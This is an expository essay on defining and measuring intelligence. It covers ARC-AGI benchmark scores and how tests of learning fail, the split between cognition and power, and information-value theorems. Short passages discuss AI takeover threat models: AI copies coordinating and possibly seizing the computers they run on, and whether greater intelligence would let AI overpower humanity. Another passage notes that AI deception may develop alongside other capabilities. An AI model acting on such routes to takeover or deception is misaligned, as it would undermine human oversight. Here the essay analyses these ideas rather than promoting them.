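Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. For example, a diagonal line might continue until it hits a red obstacle and then bounce off. The test-taker sees about three examples of the rule, receives a new grid, and has to draw the correct result from scratch within three attempts.

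The tasks require only what Chollet calls core knowledge. This covers objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, all of which people seem to grasp from birth or soon after. The tasks contain no words or pictures of familiar things. To limit the value of practice, Chollet gave every task its own rule and kept 200 tasks secret.

This design controls the knowledge the tasks require, but not the knowledge a test-taker brings. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than people shouldn't take such a test. Its main test-takers are now language models trained on much of the internet. A model's score can't be converted into skill-acquisition efficiency, because nobody knows how much knowledge the model brought to the test.

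ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the tasks harder to solve with computing power alone. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the hidden tasks, at $0.20 per task. The 2026 winner solved 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Commercial models do better. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, the table kept by the foundation that runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original test and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

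ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The human standard for each level is the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time players. Testers divide that number by the number of actions the AI needed and square the result, with no bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%.

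That standard is demanding. A person who finished every level with 44% more actions than the second-best player would score only 48%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would also score 48%. A model that scores 50% is therefore not necessarily half as good as an ordinary person.

The scores rose quickly. They depend partly on the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The alternative uses the model provider's settings, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. The standard-harness figures for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

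| Model | Release or test date | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

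GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, and the one with OpenAI's settings cost about $19,000. More thinking per move made the test cheaper because Astra wasted fewer moves. At medium effort with the standard harness, it scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,000.

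Costs also vary on the older tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found more than thousandfold differences in cost between systems with similar accuracy, and took this as support for Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. However, cost mostly reflects the amount of computing used, while Chollet's formula measures information. A cheap system may have practised on millions of similar puzzles, while an expensive one may have seen only the three examples.

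### How tests of learning fail

A high score can come from memory if test items have leaked into the training data. The usual sign is that an agent does better on published items than on hidden ones of equal difficulty, but equal difficulty is hard to establish. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the published games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% in the official results, but the published games may be easier. Another check is to change a task's appearance but not its rule, for instance by swapping the colours. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that has inferred a rule in ARC-AGI-1 can reuse it in closely related applications, as someone who understood the rule should be able to.

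Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent practice on similar ones. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data in about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Much of that drop must reflect harder tasks, since Beam 1.0, a model from the company Reflection, also fell from 74% to 23.5%. The 76% score is awkward for the test because it comes from a program that can do nothing except ARC puzzles.

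Practice may also explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model gained much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic did. ARC Prize credits better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

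Software written for a test can contain the skill that the test is supposed to measure. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The drop showed that the people who wrote the harness had done the learning.

General-purpose memory is a different kind of help. In July 2026 the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by banning harnesses made for the benchmark and allowing general settings that every customer can use. This rule is sensible, because a model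 that keeps losing its plan can't show how well it learns. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize will publish both results, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The format can also favour people, since coloured grids suit human eyes but a model may receive them as text. An agent that fails because of the format should succeed when the same problem comes in another form. For ARC-AGI-3 the format was probably not the main obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could play the familiar game almost perfectly. Wrong analogies were a bigger obstacle. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves, so its knowledge of other games slowed its learning of this one.

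*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that an agent might also be good at this style of puzzle and little else. Chollet wanted designers to show that success on a test predicts success at real tasks, but in 2025 *On the Measure of a Model* found little sign of this for the ARC tests. The newest models do well on both grid puzzles and games, which is better evidence of general learning than either result alone. But both tests draw on the same core knowledge, so they cover far less than a person can learn.

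### Learning while a model's weights are fixed

Most language models don't change their weights while people use them. *Disentangling competence and intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates three levels of cognition that help to decide whether such a model can learn. At level 1 an agent looks up a stored response to each observation, as when someone turns left at the church out of habit. At level 2 it calculates what to do from a model of its surroundings, as when someone plans a route with a mental map. Level 3 is whatever process improves the agent's models, such as correcting the map after finding a road closed. The essay reserves the word "intelligence" for level 3 and calls level 2 "understanding", but notes that some readers may prefer "fluid" and "crystallised".

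A model with fixed weights seems to have only the lower two levels. However, the essay allows it a limited form of level 3, because everything the model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. OpenAI's experiment supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so what it had learned about a game was in the conversation. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

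Learning within a conversation should count as learning, even if the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends. A person with amnesia who masters a game in an afternoon and forgets it by morning still learned it. Chollet's measure doesn't require lasting memory either, because for simplicity it resets the agent before each new task. Lasting memory does matter to an employer who wants an assistant to improve over several months, but a separate test can check for it.

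It is harder to tell whether an agent learned anything at all. A reader of the essay imagines a hunter-gatherer who can't climb a thorny tree and works out how to knock the fruit down with a long branch. The author replies that this may need only level 2, if the hunter already knows enough about branches and fruit and merely combines the facts in a new way. So a single success at a new problem may not show learning. Improvement over several attempts is better evidence, especially if it stops when the testers withhold feedback and resumes when they restore it.

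### A checklist for a fair test of learning

1. Name the range of tasks and the score that counts as success before testing, and choose a score that every agent in the comparison can reach.
2. List the knowledge that the tasks require. Then find out what each agent already knows, including whether it has practised on similar tasks.
3. Write new tasks, hide them from the agents and their developers, and replace them after use.
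4. Include tasks on which the simplest rule that fits the examples turns out to be wrong.
5. Give all agents the same examples and feedback, and record their progress at every attempt as well as their final scores.
6. Let each agent use the memory and input format that it normally has, but exclude software written for the test.
7. Test ordinary people who are new to the tasks, and report their average alongside the best human results.
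8. Change the appearance of a task after an agent has solved it, and see whether the agent can still apply the rule.
9. If the claim is that the agent retains what it learns, test it again after a delay or in a new conversation.
10. Report money, time and computing separately from the amount of experience.

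## Separating intelligence from body, resources and authority

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The LessWrong essay that distinguished three levels of cognition argues that this phrase describes general competence, and that using it for intelligence causes confusion. The essay objects to two conclusions that seem to follow from the definition. One is that a runner who loses both legs becomes less intelligent, because the runner can then achieve far fewer goals in almost any surroundings. The other is that a large company is a superintelligence, because it can build airliners and no individual can.

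The objection about losing the use of one's legs doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula. Their agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so the body is part of the environment. After the accident, the same rule operates in an environment where commands to the legs do nothing. The formula's sum already includes such environments, so the score doesn't change. But people rarely use the definition this way. They apply it to whole creatures, whole companies, and AI systems together with their tools, and the objection does apply to those uses.

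### Contributors to competence

The essay treats competence as the result of several contributors, including cognition, the process that turns observations into actions. Sensors determine what an agent can find out, limbs or other actuators determine what it can change, and speed and memory limit how much it can work out. The essay allows that there may be no fact about which of these contributors deserves the name "intelligence", and puts more weight on being able to study them one at a time.

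In extreme cases, competence and cognition can exist without each other. An agent that could directly set every part of its surroundings would achieve any goal by putting them in the state it wanted, without perceiving anything. A reader of the essay imagines the opposite, a system that forms highly accurate beliefs about the world but can't change it and doesn't want to. It would achieve nothing, yet most people would probably call it very intelligent.

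A company's advantage over one person comes largely from extra eyes, hands and working hours. A thousand translators of equal ability can finish in a day what would take one of them years. Some of the advantage is cognitive, though, because a company can divide a problem among specialists who check one another's answers. The essay criticizes people who attribute the whole advantage to intelligence and then use companies as a model for controlling superintelligent AI.

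### Changing one contributor at a time

To find out how much a contributor matters to performance on a task, one can change it, hold the others fixed and compare the results. Holding the others fixed is hard because agents adapt. Someone who loses the sight of one eye misjudges distances at first and then learns to compensate. It is therefore worth testing twice, because a test on the first day measures how much the eye contributed, while a test a year later also depends on how well the person learns.

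In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model scored much higher with the same standard harness when it could think more before each move. OpenAI's own settings raised the score further, to almost 100%, but they changed more than one thing at once, so that comparison is less clean. Someone who saw only the lowest and highest scores might think they came from two models of very different intelligence.

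Thinking time is a resource, but it helps only agents that can use it. A program that just looks up stored answers would gain nothing from an extra hour. So if two models get the same extra time and one improves much more, that is evidence that their cognition differs.

Outside a game, permissions can matter as much as tools. Suppose a firm wants a language model to recover money from suppliers who have overcharged it. The firm can let the model read its accounts, and it can also let the model write to suppliers and withhold payments. These invented figures show in how many cases out of 100 the model recovers the money.

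| Can read the accounts | Can write and withhold payment | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 35 | 70 |

For the stronger model, access to the accounts adds 60 recoveries if it also has the permissions and none if it doesn't. Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one adds 0, 5 or 35 recoveries, depending on the setup. Intelligence doesn't account for a fixed share of the success, because the contributors multiply each other's effects. The firm can still find out how much a better model would be worth in the position planned for it, which is what the firm needs to know.

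### Stalin's office

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in May 2026 that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of how intelligence relates to power because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, power depends more on the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority.

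The Stalin example works less well against Legg and Hutter's full definition, which requires success in a wide range of environments. Stalin would have had no secret police to rely on as a castaway or as a clerk in a foreign town. The example still refutes anyone who infers intelligence from what a person achieves in the position they happen to hold.

A much less intelligent successor in Stalin's office would still have inherited the army, the police and the party, so much of Stalin's power came from the office. But he won that office by outmanoeuvring able rivals in the 1920s, so some of his authority came from earlier skill, though of a kind no puzzle test would detect. An agent can use one contributor to power, such as skill, to acquire another, such as authority, and a comparison at a single moment will miss this.

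Several people replied to Patel that ability still contributes. One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Ability can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people aren't the cleverest. Suppose ability and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, which is high for a relationship of this kind. We would then expect the most powerful person in a million to be very able, about 2.4 standard deviations above average, but several thousand others in the same million would be more able.

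The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* adds that powerful people do acquire as much intelligence as they can, by hiring the physicists. It concludes that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. The example also partly supports Patel, since the physicists take orders from the people with authority.

Another reply is that AI systems needn't act alone. An AI can copy itself, and its copies can share memories, so even a single system is something like a group. A comment on Patel's essay explains why this might matter. Different people are good at planning, leading and physical work, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of copies with the same goals.

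Such copies would trust one another much more easily than people do. They would still need the consent of whoever owns the computers they run on, unless they could take control of those computers. Because they are nearly identical, they would also tend to make the same mistakes. By the LessWrong essay's accounting, a thousand copies are like the thousand translators, since they mostly add working hours.

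Patel's view is closer to this reply than the Stalin example suggests. Patel doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone, but expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. Patel also accepts that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

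### How large an advantage intelligence gives

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that greater intelligence would let AI systems overpower humanity. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American benefits from knowledge that other people built up over generations, and from banks and telephones that help strangers cooperate. Grace argues that someone twice as clever as anyone else alive would get a larger share of the technology already for sale, not technology that was twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever mathematician.

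Her evidence about individuals supports the same conclusion. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent. Across species, elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them.

Grace uses the wide range of human ability in chess to answer the objection that people are too alike in ability for such comparisons to show much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, which means the weaker player can expect about one point from 100,000 games against the stronger. By her rough figures, an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random, so the range among humans is a large part of the whole range.

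This answer also shows that an advantage in ability can be decisive when nothing else counts. So the disagreement is partly about how much real contests resemble chess. Salaries are poor evidence on that, because most of the value of a good invention goes to people other than the inventor. Laws also limit what a clever person may take from others, and an agent that could ignore them might gain far more. The comparison between elephants and gnats is poor evidence too, because the two hardly compete. Humans and elephants do compete for land, and humans decide where elephants may live. Grace would attribute that to accumulated culture, probably with good reason, but the ability to accumulate culture is itself largely cognitive.

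She also questions whether the more intelligent party must win in the long run. If Charlotte is cleverer than David but David has more money and allies, Charlotte won't necessarily end up with more control. That depends on whether her intelligence makes her resources grow faster than his, and for how long. Suppose she starts with a tenth of David's resources, and hers grow by 10% a year while his grow by 5%. She overtakes him after about 50 years. If David can tax her gains or refuse to trade with her, she may never overtake him.

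Some tasks leave little room for improvement, whatever the agent's ability. No one can reliably beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and no one can forecast the weather accurately beyond a certain point, because it is chaotic.

Grace concedes that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so if power comes from a shared stock of knowledge, they might do even better than a comparison of individual minds suggests. She also agrees that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. Her argument for doubt is strongest when applied to a few systems that are somewhat more capable than people, own nothing, and earn money only for their owners.

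### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence is the wrong property to study. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, they divide it into capability and power. They argue that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters for AI's effects. Humans have gained enormous power through tools without any comparable change in their brains. They regard AI as one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

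*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published later in 2025, responds to predictions that AI will rapidly improve itself. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The firm with the overcharging suppliers is a small example, because the better model recovered nothing without permissions.

*ai is not normal technology* makes a good objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison. If we always assess a human and AI together, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human. Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person and a computer playing chess together would beat the strongest computer alone, but from about 2013 the person added nothing. The same problem arises with AlphaFold, which the essay cites as a machine that far exceeded human performance at predicting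 protein shapes, but which Narayanan and Kapoor could equally call a tool that made biologists more capable.

Changing one contributor at a time can show how much a person and a machine each add to their joint results. One test is to remove the person and see whether the results get worse. They no longer do in chess, but they still may in a job that requires a signature or a client's trust, though the person might contribute only authority there.

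Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because large amounts of computing give a machine a decisive advantage. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* describes both predictions as already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median public forecaster and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. It also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates.

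Neither result contradicts the predictions yet, because one shows only performance equal to the best forecasters, and the other shows success in debate rather than in getting someone to act against their own interests. But both make the predictions look less likely to hold than they did in early 2025.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges the claim about outside limits, predicting that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will end up capable enough to make any list of things it can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design doesn't remove outside bottlenecks. Who is right depends on the bottleneck. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, a cleverer researcher can't shorten it but might need fewer trials. If the limit is a person's refusal, it is much less secure, because a more persuasive or useful system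 may change that person's mind.

### Speaking of capabilities

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna proposed, more modestly, that people discussing catastrophic risks from AI should say "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence". Many people associate intelligence with consciousness, or dismiss the risks because nobody can define intelligence. A system that can plan, do research and manipulate people may be dangerous whether or not it really understands anything. She would keep "intelligence" for research into questions such as whether a system has real understanding.

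The drawback is that capabilities sound like separate items that developers could choose to leave out. One reader asked, in effect, what to tell people who wonder why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception. Krakovna answered that such abilities can develop separately but will probably develop together, for instance as models get larger. Another reader suggested using both "capabilities" and "intelligence", and thought it important to include phrases like "cognitive ability" that help explain why the abilities go together and that exclude things like the strength of a robot's arm.

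Her advice works well for describing what a system can do, but less well for predicting that deception will arrive along with research skill, because that prediction depends on what causes the abilities. Someone who makes it has to argue either that the two abilities share a cognitive basis or that developers will train for both, and the word "capabilities" doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

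### Which questions need which notion

Overall competence is enough for questions about what a system will do in a known position. A hospital deciding whether to let a program order blood tests needs to know how often it orders the right tests, given the records and permissions it will have. An insurer estimating how much money an AI agent could lose needs to know which accounts it can reach. Neither needs to know whether the ability comes from the model, a database or a well-written set of instructions, as long as none of these changes.

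The cognitive notion becomes necessary when something does change. It helps an employer choose between two models for the same job, or a researcher compare a person with an octopus. It also helps predict how an agent will cope with losing a tool. Such predictions require separating learning from existing skill. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* points out that an adult with severe amnesia may be an expert and still learn nothing new. People normally learn as they act, but AI developers usually separate the two, so a model's skill in use is a poor guide to how much it will improve during use.

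Predicting who will hold power in ten years requires both notions, along with an account of who will grant the authority. A regulator deciding whether to let an AI system trade on its own faces a smaller version of this problem. The system's record without that permission reveals little about how it would act once permitted, so the regulator has to infer this from the system's cognitive abilities or test the system in a simulated market first.

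## Calculating when noticing more events helps survival

Survival, like power, depends on much besides intelligence, and people disagree about what intelligence adds. On one view, if two agents have the same body, resources, goals and surroundings, the more intelligent one is more likely to be alive at any later date. On another, greater intelligence only makes an agent's internal states and actions depend on more of what happens around it, which may lengthen its life, shorten it or make no difference. For example, a moth that flies into a candle flame dies because it responds to light, and would have lived if it were blind.

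Most of the exact results address only how valuable information is to an agent. Intelligence also includes working out what to do with information, so these results can't settle the dispute alone. But they show when noticing more is useless or harmful.

### Free information for a rational agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking before it decides, if looking is free. Suppose an agent can choose one of the acts A₁, A₂ and so on now, or can first make an observation with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. Then

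Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ),

where P(eₖ) is the probability the agent assigns to a result and EU is expected utility, the average value of an act weighted by probability. The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the value of the best act without looking. The left can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done anyway. It switches only when the result makes another act seem better.

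Suppose a mushroom has an 80% chance of being edible. The utility is 10 for eating an edible one, −100 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for leaving it. Eating it has an expected utility of 8 − 20 = −12, so a rational forager leaves it. A free, perfectly reliable test raises the expected utility from 0 to 8, because the forager can now eat the mushroom whenever it is safe. A test that reveals only the mushroom's age doesn't raise the expected utility if age is unrelated to whether the mushroom is poisonous.

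Good wasn't the first to make this argument. Ramsey (1990) had proved much the same thing in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published decades after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found another early version in a neglected paper from 1931.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, has exact probabilities and revises them by the standard rule when it learns something for certain. Looking must not itself use resources or do harm, and it must not affect the events that determine whether the acts succeed. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%.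 Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion false and questions what the proof presupposes. The conclusion certainly fails when looking changes the outcome, as when someone finds out about their own surprise party.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem is about utility, not survival. For example, a climber who thinks a 5% risk of death is too high will stay at home. If a forecast of good weather lowers the risk to 0.5%, the climber will set out. The forecast is useful by the climber's own standards, but it raises the chance of dying on the mountain that day from zero to 0.5%. A rational agent is sure to use free information to live longer only if living longer is all it wants.

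### What a cue is worth to a lineage

Natural selection gives a measure of information's value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann define this value as the largest loss of fitness that selection would favour in exchange for the ability to get the information.

A hypothetical plant lives for one year in a place where wet and dry years are equally likely. Each seedling commits early to a form suited to one kind of year. A plant leaves 4 offspring if its form matches the weather and none if it doesn't. All the plants get the same weather.

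A lineage that produces only the wet form averages two offspring per plant, but the first dry year wipes it out, and its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. A lineage that produces half of each form, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging, also averages two offspring per plant, but it gets exactly two every year. After ten years it has 1,024 descendants for every original plant. Because growth multiplies from year to year, Bergstrom and Lachmann measure it by the average logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With logarithms to base 2, doubling every year is growth of 1 bit a year.

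Now suppose that the soil temperature in spring predicts the kind of year correctly 90% of the time. The lineage does best if 90% of its plants follow this cue and 10% do the opposite. It then multiplies by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when the cue is right and by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 when it is wrong, so its growth is

0.9 × log₂ 3.6 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.4 = 1.531 bits a year.

The cue therefore adds 0.531 bits, which equals the mutual information between the cue and the weather. The cue reduces uncertainty about the year from 1 bit to an average of 0.469 bits, a difference of 0.531. If matched plants left 40 offspring instead of 4, the growth rates with and without the cue would rise equally, so the gain would stay the same.

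The reason is easier to see with ten equally likely kinds of year, each needing a different form of plant. Without a cue, a lineage can match only a tenth of its plants to each kind of year. A cue that narrows the ten possibilities to five lets it match a fifth to each, so twice as many survive. The cue provides 1 bit of information because it halves the number of possibilities, and it adds 1 bit of growth because it doubles the growth factor.

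The table varies the plant example while keeping the same cue.

| Change to the example | Growth without the cue | Growth with the cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Mismatched plants leave 3 offspring | 1.81 | 1.96 | 0.15 |
| Both forms leave 4 offspring every year | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| The sense organ costs 20% of offspring | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| The sense organ costs 40% of offspring | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
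| Every plant follows the cue | 1.00 | Lineage dies out | – |

The cue carries 0.531 bits about the weather in every row. Bergstrom and Lachmann prove that, in their model, the gain cannot exceed the mutual information, but it can be much smaller. If both forms do equally well every year, plants that follow the cue gain nothing, though they are just as sensitive to soil temperature as before. A cue is also worthless if it is too weak to change the best choice. If 95% of years are wet, mismatched plants still leave 3 offspring, and the cue is right 60% of the time, the wet form is the best choice whatever the cue indicates.

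The cue multiplies yearly growth by about 1.44, so a sense organ that reduces offspring by more than about 31% lowers growth overall. *Information theory and adaptation* (Nemenman, 2011) adds that one must also discount the cue's benefit for delay and for how well the organism can use what it learns. Sensing soil temperature, for example, doesn't help once the seeds have germinated. Some bacteria hedge without waiting for a cue. A small fraction of their cells stop dividing even when no antibiotic is present, and those cells are the most likely to survive if one arrives.

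In the last row, the first false cue kills every plant, and the chance of getting through ten years without one is only 35%. A lineage that ignored the cue and hedged would outlast one that followed it, even though following the cue gives each plant the most offspring on average.

These calculations measure how much a lineage grows, not how long one individual lives. A plant has a 90% chance of matching the year if it follows the cue and a 10% chance if it goes against it, so each plant would be better off following it. But the lineage grows more in the long run if some plants don't.

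The calculation also assumes that the whole population faces the same risk. Bergstrom and Lachmann contrast drought, which affects every plant, with predation, which mostly affects individuals. If each plant had its own independent weather, a false cue would never mislead all of them at once, and every plant could safely follow its cue. A large population would then multiply by 3.6 a year instead of 2. This gain of 0.85 bits is more than the mutual information, so their upper bound doesn't apply to risks that individuals face independently.

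### Information an agent needs in order to persist

A measure based on offspring is of little use for a robot or for a person's own survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed one that works for any physical system. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for it to keep existing. To find it, one scrambles the correlations between systems and their surroundings and checks whether the systems persist less well over a chosen period.

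Some birds hide food and remember where. If we swapped these birds between forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of them would starve within a year. Rocks swapped between fields would weather much as before. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air would also be much the same an hour later.

Scrambling only some of the correlations shows which information matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine an agent with 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. One bit identifies which of two places has food. The other 1,000 make the agent extremely sensitive to its surroundings, as measured in bits, but make no difference to its survival.

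They also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits of information. But it can eat anything within one step, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or already within reach. That takes 1.37 bits, and scrambling the rest of the information doesn't reduce the agent's chances of survival.

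Information can also do harm. In another version of the simulation, the agent moves away from the food it has located, so scrambling its information would improve its chances of survival. Better senses would make this agent more likely to starve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's count of semantic bits includes harmful ones, so a high count doesn't show that the information helps. To find out, one has to check whether scrambling the information lowers or raises persistence.

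In theory, acquiring one bit of information at room temperature can take as little as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with a hamburger that contains a million joules and is in one of two places. If the agent has time to visit only one, knowing which to choose gains it an extra half a million joules on average. An animal uses energy mostly to grow and run the eyes and nerves that collect the bit, which is why the plant's sense organ can use more energy than it helps the plant gain.

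The result also depends on the time period considered, the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and the measure of persistence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by low entropy, meaning the system stays within a narrow range of states. They acknowledge that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so this measure can't show whether a system has remained the same kind of thing.

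### A forager with an unreliable sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) measures persistence by expected lifetime. Its simulated forager moves across a plane, burns fuel at a steady rate and dies when the fuel runs out. It detects food up to 4 units away, turns towards it and collects it once within 1 unit. The researchers added random errors to the direction it turned, then measured the average lifetime of 10,000 foragers at each of 200 levels of error.

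Lifetime hardly changed until the errors reached about 14.5° to either side, and then it fell steeply. A forager that misjudges the direction by less than this still passes close enough to collect the food, after a slightly longer trip. The threshold in bits per sighting is

log₂(π / sin⁻¹(r/R)),

where R is the distance at which the forager detects food, r is the distance at which it can collect it, and the angle is in radians. With R = 4 and r = 1, the threshold is about 3.6 bits. A sensor accurate to within 1° would supply about 7.5 bits, more than twice as much, but would add almost nothing to the forager's lifetime.

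The threshold was the same for every speed and all four search strategies the researchers tried. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in other models, including one of a planet whose living things help regulate its climate.

A forager with a useless sensor still finds some food by chance. At its break-even speed, these finds would replace all the fuel it uses. If it moves at half that speed, it lives on average twice as long as its starting fuel would last. As its speed approaches break-even, its expected lifetime grows without limit. So where food is plentiful enough, an agent can live a very long time without noticing where anything is.

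The extra accuracy is harmless in this model because it uses no fuel. If it did, a forager above the threshold would live longer with a worse sensor. The forager also has no rivals, and a shorter route might matter a great deal if another forager were heading for the same food.

### When other agents notice the same things

In the minority game, agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Wakeling and Bak (2001), in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, simulated the game with 251 agents, each controlled by a small neural network that learned from its mistakes. An agent with a memory of 3 had a record of which side won each of the last three rounds.

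In a population with memory lengths from 1 to 8, agents with longer memories did better, up to a point. But no agent won half the time, so all of them would have done better by tossing a coin. Agents with the same memory length tended to reach the same conclusion, and in this game the majority loses.

Wakeling and Bak explain the crowding with a short calculation for agents that all have the same memory. When a pattern of past results recurs, the previous winners repeat their choice. About half of the previous losers join them, and the other half keep their old choice and become the new minority. If x is the share of agents that won last time, the share that wins next time is about (1 − x)/2. The winning share settles at one third, so two thirds of the agents lose.

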